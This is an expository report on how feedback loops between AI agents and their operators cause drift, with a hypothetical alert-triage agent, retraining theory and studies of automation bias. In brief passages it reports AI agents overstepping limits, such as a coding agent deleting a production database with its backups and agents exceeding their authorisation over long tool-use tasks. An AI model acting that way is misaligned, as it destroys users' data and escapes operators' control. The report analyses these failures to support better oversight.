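# Feedback loops between AI agents and human operators, and the drift they cause in live systems

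## Agents, operators, feedback loops and drift

When an organisation uses an AI agent, a feedback loop forms if the agent's behaviour changes what people do and their actions then change the agent's later behaviour or scope. People may come to trust or doubt the agent, read its work closely or skim it, correct it, and widen or narrow what it may do. Some loops shrink an early error, while others preserve or enlarge it. Drift is a gradual, unintended movement of the combined system of agent and people away from its intended behaviour.

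In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal and acts on other systems, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the term similarly in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* and treat autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much the system completes between points of human involvement. An operator is a person who directs, approves, corrects or supervises an agent in use. The operator is often also the user who wants the task finished, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) base their argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* on that double role.

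A live system is one in real use, where a wrong action affects real accounts, machines or people. The setting matters because behaviour can keep changing after testing ends. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, calls for monitoring partly because some systems continue to "learn" in service.

### An alert-triage agent

A hypothetical company's security software raises several hundred alerts a day, most of them false alarms. An agent reads each alert, looks up the relevant logs, proposes either closing the alert as harmless or escalating it for investigation, and gives its reasons in a few lines. An analyst accepts, changes or rejects each proposal. The agent stores some of the analysts' corrections as notes and retrieves them when a similar alert arrives.

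At the start, the team wrote down a rule that the agent must escalate any login through the remote-support program that does not match a booked support session. This rule is the baseline, the record of intended behaviour against which the team can later measure drift. The agent's one small fault is that it sometimes closes an unbooked login as "routine support", because nearly all such logins are routine.

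Real systems come close to this. Microsoft offers a triage agent that resolves alerts it classes as false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built and deployed in a large university's security centre, where six analysts used it on 108 real alerts. The agent had read-only access to the centre's systems, so any changes it caused there came through the analysts.

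### Four routes of influence

The agent's output can change people's judgement. An analyst who sees forty remote logins labelled "routine support" may begin to see such logins as routine, including ones that a colleague reports by telephone and the agent never handled. In the university centre, 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%) contained wording from the agent's draft, but the agent's verdict matched the analyst's in only 67%, so the analysts clearly kept some independent judgement. However, they had the draft in front of them as they worked, and Banstola and colleagues accept that they were not independent judges of its accuracy. The 67% therefore includes any cases where the agent swayed the analyst, as well as those where it was right.

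People also check an agent less closely once it has a good record. After a few hundred sound proposals, the analyst in the invented company reads the verdict and skips the logs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Repetition alone may also make people less careful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers met a dangerous command among the permission prompts of the company's coding agent. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline took place within a session in a test environment, so it is evidence more about tiredness or habit than about trust built up over months.

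Fewer approvals do not always mean less oversight, either. Experienced users of the same coding agent let it run without approving each step but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on an earlier Anthropic study.

People also influence the agent, through approvals and corrections. In Microsoft's product, an analyst can change a classification and write a reason, which the software at first keeps only for audit. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, the software turns the reason into a "lesson" and shows a preview. Once the analyst saves the lesson, it enters the agent's memory and counts as evidence when similar alerts arrive. Microsoft limits this feature to email and collaboration alerts. The university analysts could make broader changes by rewriting the system prompt, the standing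 instructions that set the agent's workflow and report layout, and 55 of the 108 tickets ran under a prompt that an analyst had written.

Whether this helps depends on the quality of people's feedback. If the invented company retrains its agent on accepted proposals, every unbooked login that a tired analyst waved through becomes an example of a correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which weak approvals reward confident, easily skimmed output, and that output makes the next approval weaker. They argue that this could happen but do not report observing it.

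The last route is the least visible because it involves outcomes that go unrecorded. When the agent escalates an alert, someone investigates and the company learns whether there was an attack. A closed alert may get no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out, so a dismissed attack can proceed undetected. If an intruder uses the remote-support program and the agent closes the alert, the file shows one more harmless login. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, find the same problem in lending and hiring, where a credit model learns about repayment only from people who received a loan and a hiring model learns only about candidates the employer hired. The agent therefore seems seldom wrong to analysts who consult the file, and a model retrained on it learns from the same incomplete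 records.

### Drift in the joint system

All of this can happen without the model changing. In an invented example, the agent makes 1,000 proposals a month and gets 20 wrong, with the same model, notes and instructions throughout. In January the analysts catch 15, and the other five become escaped errors, meaning agent errors that pass human review and take effect. By June the analysts read faster and catch only five, so 15 escape.

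The harm has tripled, but the team probably counts only the errors it catches, and that count has fallen from 15 to five. The agent now looks three times as reliable as it did in January, which seems to justify checking even less, or letting the agent close remote-login alerts with no review at all. This completes the feedback loop, because the agent's apparent record weakens the checking, and weaker checking widens the agent's scope by letting more of its proposals take effect.

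An agent's permissions can also grow unnoticed. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written at least one standing rule that lets shell commands run without asking, and the share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It is unclear from these figures why users added the rules or whether harm followed, but the rules widen the agent's scope without any change to the model. Wang and colleagues, who studied 695 documented incidents, likewise sort failures that build up over time into changes in the agent's behaviour, in its authority and in the user's reliance on it. Monitoring only the agent's answers would miss the changes in authority and reliance.

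An agent's behaviour can change even when its model does not. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents whose model stays frozen while their behaviour shifts with the stored episodes they reuse. In the alert-triage company, a new note can change later verdicts, just as retraining could.

The phrase "human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve something, and approval alone does not create a feedback loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) reserves the word "loop" for systems in which human feedback helps the machine improve. That definition is usefully more precise than common usage, but it is too narrow for agents. In the January-to-June example, nobody teaches the machine anything, yet the agent and its operator still influence each other.

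### Changes that need no loop

Engineers use "drift" for several other things. The oldest technical sense is concept drift, in which the relation between a model's inputs and the right answers changes over time. If the invented company moves its support staff to night shifts, a login at 3 a.m. stops being suspicious, and an agent that was right to flag it becomes wrong, even though neither the agent nor its operators influenced the other. Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the word more broadly, for silent deviations from intended behaviour in systems where people, AI and automatic controllers share control. Their benchmark adds artificial deviations to records of household tasks, with causes that include moved objects, sensor errors and rules that change partway through. They model another group of cases on the regressions that can follow a model update. Each of these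 can move a system away from its baseline without a feedback loop.

Drift is gradual, so a single failure is not drift, however bad it is. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Loose permissions made the deletion possible, and a feedback loop may have loosened them, but the deletion itself was a single event.

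An agent can also drift within one long task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how agents exceed their authorisation over many steps of tool use. Among tasks where this happened at least once, it happened in about 83–86% of repeated runs. This consistency suggests that the model and the task can cause the drift without any change in operators' habits between runs. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes a slower decline over extended interactions, again without any update to the model's parameters, though its results come from simulation. It attributes the decline partly to agents taking their own accumulated context as input, which is a kind of feedback loop that doesn't involve an operator.

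### The cut-the-path test

We can distinguish these cases by asking whether the change would still have happened if influence between the agent and its operators had run in only one direction.

The loop caused a change if cutting the influence in either direction, on its own, would have prevented it. With the influence of the agent on the analysts cut, the analysts judge and check exactly as they did at the start, whatever the agent does. With the influence of the analysts on the agent cut, nothing the analysts do alters the agent's notes, instructions, training data or permissions, or the share of its proposals that take effect. If the change would have happened despite both cuts, the loop did not cause it. If only one cut would have prevented it, the influence ran in one direction only. For example, analysts might pick up the agent's clipped prose style in reports that the agent never reads.

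This reasoning follows Pagan and colleagues, who distinguish closed-loop systems, whose output returns as an input, from open-loop systems, whose output does not. On their account, retraining alone does not create a loop. If new examples enter the training data regardless of what the system decided, the system has a memory and changes over time, but its decisions do not steer the change. In practice, a loop often causes only part of the change. If cutting the loop would have halved the change, the loop accounts for half of it.

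If the vendor swaps the model overnight and the agent closes a fifth more alerts the next morning, the jump is not loop-driven, because cutting the loop in either direction would not have prevented it. Later changes may be loop-driven, though. Analysts who learned to skim the old model's proposals may go on skimming the new one's, and the extra errors that escape then depend on a habit the old model helped to form. People can also cause a sudden change. Midway through the university deployment, Banstola and colleagues added a revised default prompt because analysts had told them what they wanted to read. Without that influence from people to agent, there would have been no revision. The date of a change in the log therefore doesn't establish its cause.

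Fraudsters who adapt are harder to classify. If criminals notice which fake payment requests get through and write more of them, that is a feedback loop of the kind Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, because the people subject to the decisions react to them strategically. Their examples include sites where violations increase when inspectors stay away. But this loop connects the agent to outsiders, and the criminals would still learn from what gets through if everything between the agent and the analysts were frozen. The loop between agent and analysts is part of the cause, however, if the criminals succeed only because review has grown lax. In that case, the analysts would have stopped the new messages had checking stayed at its January level.

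The third case looks like ordinary, healthy practice. The agent in the invented company closes an unbooked login as routine support, and an analyst pastes its explanation into the team's case notes. Months later the agent retrieves that note, under a human colleague's name, and closes a similar login with more confidence. If analysts had written their own notes, the error would not have entered the file. If the agent had been unable to retrieve the notes, the error would not have come back. Either of these differences would have prevented the change in the agent's behavior, so the change is loop-driven, even though no one retrained the model and no analyst had to believe the explanation.

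Each step is plausible on present evidence, although Banstola and colleagues traced the agent's text only into closing reports, not into later verdicts. Microsoft gives analysts a menu option that copies the agent's classification details to the clipboard. In the university centre, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty from 26 of the 108 reports before filing them, which made those reports firmer than the drafts. They often had good reason, since they knew things about their network that the agent could not look up. For the step from filed reports back to the agent, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to replicate errors in the past records they retrieve, and can amplify them.

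This is a loop between agent and operators because an analyst does the copying. An agent that writes directly to its own memory can go wrong in a similar way without anyone else involved. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines how a stored error shapes new work and then passes into the next stored entry. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), the misleading majority in an agent's store consists of the agent's own earlier entries, with no attacker involved. Removing the analysts would change nothing in those systems, but at the alert-triage company it would stop the error at the first paste.

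## When a loop corrects an error and when it enlarges it

An error that passes from an agent to its analysts and back may return larger, smaller or unchanged. If the analysts read the logs themselves, they catch part of it, and only the rest reaches the agent's next version. The loop gain is the error's size after one full trip round the loop divided by its size before.

The simplest way to work with gain is to describe the agent by a single number, such as the percentage of alerts it escalates. Suppose the invented alert-triage company retrains its agent every month, fitting it again on the decisions analysts made while the last version was in use. Call the agent's escalation percentage f. Then

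f(next) = s + b × f(now)

where s is the part of the training signal that does not depend on the agent, and b is the gain. If the analysts ignored the agent completely, b would be 0 and the next version would simply learn s. If b is 0.5, two agents that start ten points apart are five points apart after one round and two and a half after the next.

At a stable point, retraining no longer changes the agent, so f(next) equals f(now). If we call both values f, then f = s + bf, so f = s/(1 − b). Each round multiplies the agent's distance from that point by b.

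When b is between 0 and 1, the agent approaches the stable point from one side. A negative b means that the analysts overcorrect. If the right rate is 20% and the agent escalates only 10%, a b of −0.5 gives rates of 10, 25, 17.5 and 21.25, so the swings shrink. With b at −1, the rate alternates between 10 and 30 forever, and with b at −1.2 it runs 10, 32, 5.6, 37.3, with each swing wider than the last. When b is above 1, the error grows in the same direction every round until something outside the equation stops it (a percentage cannot fall below zero). The formula s/(1 − b) still gives a number in that case, but retraining moves the agent away from it. When b is exactly 1, there is no stable point unless s is zero.

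A loop whose gain lies between −1 and 1 is a balancing loop, because it shrinks a one-off error. It offers less protection against errors that recur or persist, as many do.

### A one-point shortfall

Suppose that 20% of alerts truly need escalation. The analysts' labels give weight b to the agent's percentage and weight 1 − b to the truth, and then fall one point short, perhaps because every escalation means extra work. All of these numbers are invented. The retrained agent reproduces the labels:

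f(next) = b × f(now) + (1 − b) × 20 − 1

Here s is 20(1 − b) − 1, and the stable point is 20 − 1/(1 − b). With no loop (b = 0), the agent would settle at 19%, one point too low. It settles at 18% when b is 0.5 and at 10% when b is 0.9. When b is 0.95, it eventually escalates nothing.

The analysts' own error stays at one point a month. The total grows because the agent carries most of last month's error into this month's labels, where the analysts add another point. With b at 0.9, the total error is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which sums to 10 points.

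| Retrainings | Agent's rate, b = 0.5 | Agent's rate, b = 0.9 | Error at b = 0.9 (points) | Gap between agent and labels at b = 0.9 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 18.1% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 18.1% | 15.9% | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 18.0% | 13.5% | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 18.0% | 11.2% | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| In the end | 18% | 10% | 10 | 0 |

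A team that tracked only the gap between the agent's escalation rate and the analysts' would see steady improvement while the agent got worse. At the start, the agent is exactly right and the labels disagree with it. At the stable point, the labels' escalation rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 − 1, or 10%, which matches the agent's. But out of 1,000 alerts, 200 need escalation and the agent escalates only 100, so it misses at least 100. To find this error, the company would need a blind audit, in which someone who has not seen the agent's answers checks random cases.

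Without the shortfall, the same gain only slows correction. An agent that began at 10% would climb back towards 20%, halving its error in one retraining when b is 0.5 and in about seven when b is 0.9. High gain therefore makes old errors last longer and multiplies any error that people or the training process add in each round.

### Where the recurring error comes from

Errors can come from tired or hurried analysts, and laboratory experiments suggest that people can also absorb an AI system's bias. Training can also introduce errors by itself. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of photographs of health workers in which nothing distinguishes the nurses from the doctors, and two-thirds are labelled "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label will label them all "nurse", and its output then skews the next training set towards nurses. A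 model that assigns the two labels at random, in the original proportion, leaves the balance unchanged. An alert-triage agent faces the same problem. If a third of the alerts of some ambiguous kind need escalation, the best guess for each one is to close it, so an agent that always makes the best guess escalates none of them.

Taori and Hashimoto also derived a limit on how far such errors can build up. They assume that each round adds a batch of fresh human labels and a batch of labels from the latest model to the training set. If each training run adds no more than a certain amount of bias, the total bias never exceeds that amount multiplied by the ratio of all new labels to human ones. With nine model labels for every human one, the multiplier is ten. This multiplier equals the factor 1/(1 − b) in the escalation example if b is the model's share of the new labels.

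The limit assumes that the human labels come from people the model has not influenced. Analysts who read the agent's draft before deciding would not meet that condition, so a company that counts their labels as human will underestimate the loop's gain. In experiments with trained models, Taori and Hashimoto found that feedback amplified gender bias in photo descriptions, and toxicity and repetition in generated text. Text generators that sampled from the range of likely continuations were considerably more stable than those that searched for the most likely one.

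### Performative prediction

The escalation example assumes a value for the gain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the first general answer to how strongly a model can influence its own data before retraining no longer settles on a stable model. In its framework, each setting of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, produces its own distribution of data. The paper studies repeated retraining, in which each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model produced.

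Their condition combines three quantities, here called r, q and c in place of the paper's Greek letters:

- r is the model's influence on the data. Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data by at most r × d.
- q is the smoothness of the loss, the score that training tries to minimise. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move.
- c is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises on either side of its lowest point.

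If two deployed models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most r × d, so the slopes that guide the next round of training differ by at most q × r × d. When the training loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature c, that difference shifts its lowest point by at most (rq/c) × d. If rq/c is below 1, the retrained models are therefore closer together than the original two. Repeated retraining then brings every starting model toward the same stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most rq/c.

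The gain is therefore at most rq/c. In the escalation example, if training minimises squared error, q equals c and r is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions is dropped. In their simplest counterexample, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts one half or more and always 1 when it predicts less, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A security team could create a similar cycle by blocking an address whenever the agent rates attacks from it as likely. The attacks stop, the next version learns to rate the address as safe, the team unblocks it, and the attacks resume. With a sharp threshold like this, a tiny change in the prediction can flip the outcome, so no finite r describes the model's influence. Agents that must either escalate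 or close an alert use thresholds constantly.

Even when retraining converges on a stable model, another model might have a lower expected error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified version, suppose the chance is 60% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 63.3%, because the coin then lands heads 63.3% of the time. Yet a forecast of 70% has a lower expected squared error. The coin then lands heads 65% of the time, so the forecast is five points off, but the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when predictions only weakly influence outcomes and the loss function is strongly curved.

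Both standards measure a model against data it helped create. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to doubt the model. In alert triage, the login either was or was not an attack, and a stable model can still be wrong about it.

### Strong influence

The 2021 guarantee covers only weak influence. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) works out what is still achievable when influence is strong. He applies the recursion to a whole set of predictions, one for each kind of case. In his example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the site displays it, and the site bases that prominence on the viewing time the model predicted. Quality is the "stable signal", the part that does not depend on the model.

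The first remedy is regularisation, which here means adding a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of size p the recursion becomes

f(next) = (s + b × f(now)) / (1 + p)

and the gain falls from b to b/(1 + p). For any positive b, however large, a penalty greater than b − 1 brings the gain below 1. The predictions then settle at s/(1 + p − b).

Suppose two kinds of alert have stable signals of 4 and 2 on a risk score, and the gain is 3. Without a penalty, the scores grow without limit. A penalty of 5 cuts the gain to 0.5, and the scores settle at about 1.33 and 0.67, so the first is still twice the second. Hardt describes this as converging to the direction of the signal, meaning that the predictions are in the right proportion to each other but are the wrong size.

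The other remedy is to rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that this also leads to the right direction for any positive gain and almost any starting point, although it is slow when the predictions strongly influence the outcomes. For example, if clicks depend 90% on a site's own ranking and 10% on an item's quality, repeated retraining with rescaling will still end up ranking items by quality.

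That is enough for a site that needs only an ordering, but an agent that escalates everything above a fixed score also needs the scores to be the right size. If the company's cut-off were 1.5, its agent would escalate both kinds of alert in the example based on their stable signals, but neither based on the settled scores.

A stable signal can still be wrong, because the theorem requires only that it not depend on the model. If analysts had treated every remote-support login as routine for years before the agent arrived, that habit would be part of the stable signal, and retraining would preserve it. In the escalation example, s already contains the missing point.

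### Estimating gain from three versions

Hardt also shows how to estimate gain from three successive versions of a model. For a single number, the estimate is the second change divided by the first:

b = (f3 − f2) / (f2 − f1)

For many predictions, the estimate is the average product of each case's two changes, divided by the average square of the first change. If training included a penalty, multiplying the result by 1 + p recovers b.

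In the escalation example with a gain of 0.9, the first three rates are 20, 19 and 18.1. The changes are −1 and −0.9, and their ratio gives an estimated gain of 0.9. Then s is 19 − 0.9 × 20, or 1, and the stable point is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. After two retrainings, the company could predict that its agent was heading for 10% and stop. But it could not tell from the three versions alone that the right answer is 20%.

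The calculation assumes that the rate is measured exactly, which no company does. If each version learns its rate from 1,000 fresh alerts, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 1.3 points, which is more than either change in the example.

The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 and the share of alerts that need escalation drops from 20% to 18% after the first retraining, because attackers have moved on. The agent's escalation rate goes from 20% to 19% to 17.5%, and the formula gives a gain of 1.5. The company would think it had a runaway loop, when the loop was mild and fewer alerts needed escalation. Hardt acknowledges this limit and shows that the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates the gain once the signal or the gain varies over time.

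In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat it as the usual case that models shift their own data while the world also changes for other reasons. They replace the fixed stable point with one that tracks the changing environment. Hardt proves that the influence of the first model still fades if the gain varies but always stays below 1 by some margin.

Gain can also differ between kinds of alert, for instance if analysts defer to the agent more on cases they find hard. Suppose malware alerts have a stable signal of 4 and a gain of 0.2, while remote logins have a stable signal of 3 and a gain of 0.7. Retraining without a penalty brings malware alerts to 5 and remote logins to 10, which reverses their order. So even the ranking is reliable only if the agent influences people about equally across the cases it ranks.

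### Stability by mixing models

The alternating example has no single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, address this by letting the system choose at random among several models. They use an online learner, which updates with each new observation. The learner must have "no regret", meaning that over a long run its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model picked in hindsight. They prove that choosing at random among the learner's past versions gives a stable mixture, so no fixed model would have done better on average on the data the mixture produces.

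The proof assumes no limit on how the models influence people, because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees the model before choosing the data, and people who react to a deployed model can do nothing worse than that. In the alternating example, retraining on the full history instead of only the latest data produces versions that approach one half. A similar guarantee holds when the data depend on every model deployed so far, which matters because analysts remember how last month's agent behaved.

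Reaching stability this way may take a great many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to roughly d × log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the tolerated departure from stability. After each deployment, their algorithm estimates which way the loss slopes and discards part of the remaining space of models. Tightening e from 0.01 to 0.0001 about doubles the number of deployments. Under the earlier guarantee, it would take roughly a hundred times as many or more. They prove that when e is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. If influence is weak enough that rq/c is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives one stable model.

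These results are mathematically strong but hard to apply to current agents. The method with few deployments needs a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, and neural networks generally have non-convex losses. The same paper includes a non-convex example in which every possible mixture is unstable by a fixed amount. A large language model also has billions of parameters, so a bound proportional to d is too large to help a team that updates its agent once a month. According to the earlier of the two papers, a stable solution can also, in the worst case, have the highest possible loss on the data it produces.

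### Settled and wrong

A training loss that falls and levels off can mislead engineers, who commonly take it as a sign of success. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, gave it wrong answers for some of them, and then let the model's own answers update the training set. The loss fell towards a steady level while accuracy on the affected problems declined.

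In a test with an image classifier, researchers altered half the labels in one class based on the model's current guess. They changed the label to the most likely of the wrong answers if the guess was right, and used the guess as the label if it was wrong. Average accuracy on that class ended between about 23% and 50%, depending on how long they kept altering labels. The researchers designed the bias in all of these experiments, so the results show that a settled model can be badly wrong, but not how often real models are.

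Zhang and colleagues also tried to undo an entrenched error. In a simulated search for the best experimental conditions, the model ranked one region above a better one in each of 19 preselected runs. New measurements aimed at that ranking corrected it more effectively than the same number of general measurements. But the researchers knew which belief to test, while the alert-triage company would first have to suspect that its agent closes too many remote logins.

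### From retrained predictors to agents with operators

The theorems above concern predictors that someone retrains, and their proofs do not cover the extension to agents with operators. An agent may change through stored notes, edited instructions or wider permissions, each with its own delay and perhaps its own gain. In the earlier January-to-June example, nobody retrained anything, so f would have to stand for something else, such as the share of proposals that analysts read closely.

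The basic theory also describes people poorly because it assumes, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, that deploying the same model always produces the same data. An analyst may read the same agent's output carefully in January and quickly in June. Later work, including Farina and Perdomo's, lets the data depend on history, but only by using a weaker notion of stability.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies people who work with a model's help and whose decisions become its next training labels. It keeps the truth fixed, as in the escalation example, and lets only the quality of the labels change. Successive versions of the model get better if people improve on its suggestions and worse if people make those suggestions worse. A firm that measures its model against its own staff's decisions cannot tell which is happening, because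 it has no independent record of the truth.

They tested the idea in an online experiment that 1,408 people completed. Participants chose from 18 items to pack the most valuable knapsack they could within a weight limit, and some of them saw a model's suggestion. People reached 89.4% of the best possible value when the suggestions were worth about 72% of it, and 92.6% when the suggestions were worth 92%. A 20-point difference between the models thus led to a difference of about three points between the people, which implies a gain of roughly 0.16. A straight line through those two results has its stable point between 92% and 93%, close to the researchers' own estimate of about 92%.

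This loop corrects errors quickly but settles about eight points short of the best answer. Participants sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one the model had offered. If they had always kept the better of the two, the loop would have settled at a higher score. In a separate part of the experiment, where people worked without suggestions, bonus payments did not improve their performance.

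Sühr and colleagues inferred the course of the retraining sequence from how people responded to models of different quality, rather than running the sequence. They trained those models on optimal solutions instead of people's answers. The task may also partly explain the low gain. The screen showed participants the value of their own solution beside that of the model's, so they could see at once which was better. An analyst reviewing a proposal to close an alert has no such values to compare.

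## How an agent's mistakes change its operators' judgement

Operators who cannot quickly check a model's answers may start to make its consistent errors in their own judgements. Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They describe a loop in which slightly biased people produce a more biased AI system, which then makes other people more biased.

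### Twelve faces

In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first block of trials, where they gave that answer 57% of the time, compared with about 52% afterwards.

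Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad, a bias about five times as large as the one in the human answers. The bias came from those answers, because the same kind of network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when trained on correct labels.

A new group of 50 people first did the task alone and called 49.9% of arrays more sad. They then judged 300 more with the network as a partner. For each array they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and chose whether to switch. In their initial answers, before seeing the network's, they called 56.3% of these arrays more sad on average. That share rose from 50.7% in the first block with the network to 61.4% in the last.

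### Why the network enlarged the bias

The network exaggerates people's bias for the same reason as with the ambiguous photographs of nurses and doctors. If 100 arrays look alike to the network and people labelled 53 of them "more sad", its best guess for every one is "more sad". This increases the bias from three percentage points above an even split to 50. When the faces are clearly more sad or more happy, giving the same answer every time would match fewer of people's labels than judging each array separately.

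Glickman and Sharot checked the explanation with two artificial sets of labels, both with a bias of 3%. The network's bias stayed at 3% when the labels were otherwise correct, but rose to 50% when they were otherwise random, meaning it called every array more sad. The participants' real labels, which were right 63% of the time, fell between these extremes and gave a bias of 15%.

An alert-triage company should therefore worry about inconsistent labels as well as biased ones. If two teams of analysts have the same slight preference for closing alerts, the team whose members disagree more will probably end up with the more biased agent.

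### Human partners and false descriptions

The bias did not grow when people learned from other people. Another 50 participants studied answers from the first group and then judged ten new arrays each. They called 54.8% of the arrays "more sad", which was not significantly different from the first group's 53%. A further group then worked with these people's answers instead of the network's, and the share of "more sad" judgements in their own first answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

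The human partners were biased by about five points and the network by 15, so participants had less bias to pick up from the human partners. That null result therefore does not show that people would resist a colleague as biased as the network.

The researchers misled two more groups about their partner. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

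| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Answers switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants who believed their partner was an AI changed their answer in about a third of disagreements, whether or not it was one. Participants' own first answers drifted more than twice as much with the network's answers as with people's, although believing the partner was an AI also added to the drift over time. How often operators accept an agent's proposals may therefore be a poor guide to how much their own judgement has changed.

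### Switching an answer on the spot

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. An analyst makes an error of commission by closing a suspicious login on the agent's advice, and an error of omission by ignoring an intrusion because the agent never flagged it.

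Anchoring is a related effect in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it, whoever supplied it. In practice the two effects are hard to separate, because most tools display their answer before the user has formed one. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. Thinking first helps but does not eliminate the problem, since participants in the face experiment always answered first and still gave way in a third of disagreements.

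Experts also follow wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

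*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT suggestions they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose suggestions had no deliberate errors, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

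Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, so the drop combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of help from good ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, so the advice itself did some harm.

How much an agent's mistakes affect its operators' judgement depends on what the screen displays. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians suggestions from a ChatGPT model, with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy record and a confidence rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the suggestions.

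### Judging later cases alone

The rise in first answers to the faces suggests that accepting a bad suggestion often changes how an operator judges later cases. In their second main experiment, Glickman and Sharot explored what kind of error carries over.

In one experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving from left to right. Each worked in turn with three algorithms: an accurate one, one whose estimates were about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one whose errors were just as large but went in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm's before seeing it, so they could not copy it.

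With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates rose from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. The algorithm with scattered errors caused no significant shift. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot repeated the biased and accurate conditions over five blocks, with 50 new people per condition. They found a bias of 5.0 points with the biased algorithm and an improvement of 3.6 points with the accurate one, and both effects grew with exposure.

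Operators are more likely to pick up an agent's mistake if it is consistent than if it is random. If an agent keeps closing unbooked remote logins as "routine support", its analysts may learn to do the same. An agent that misses the same number of alerts at random gives them no pattern to learn. When the agent is right, the same process can correct people's mistakes.

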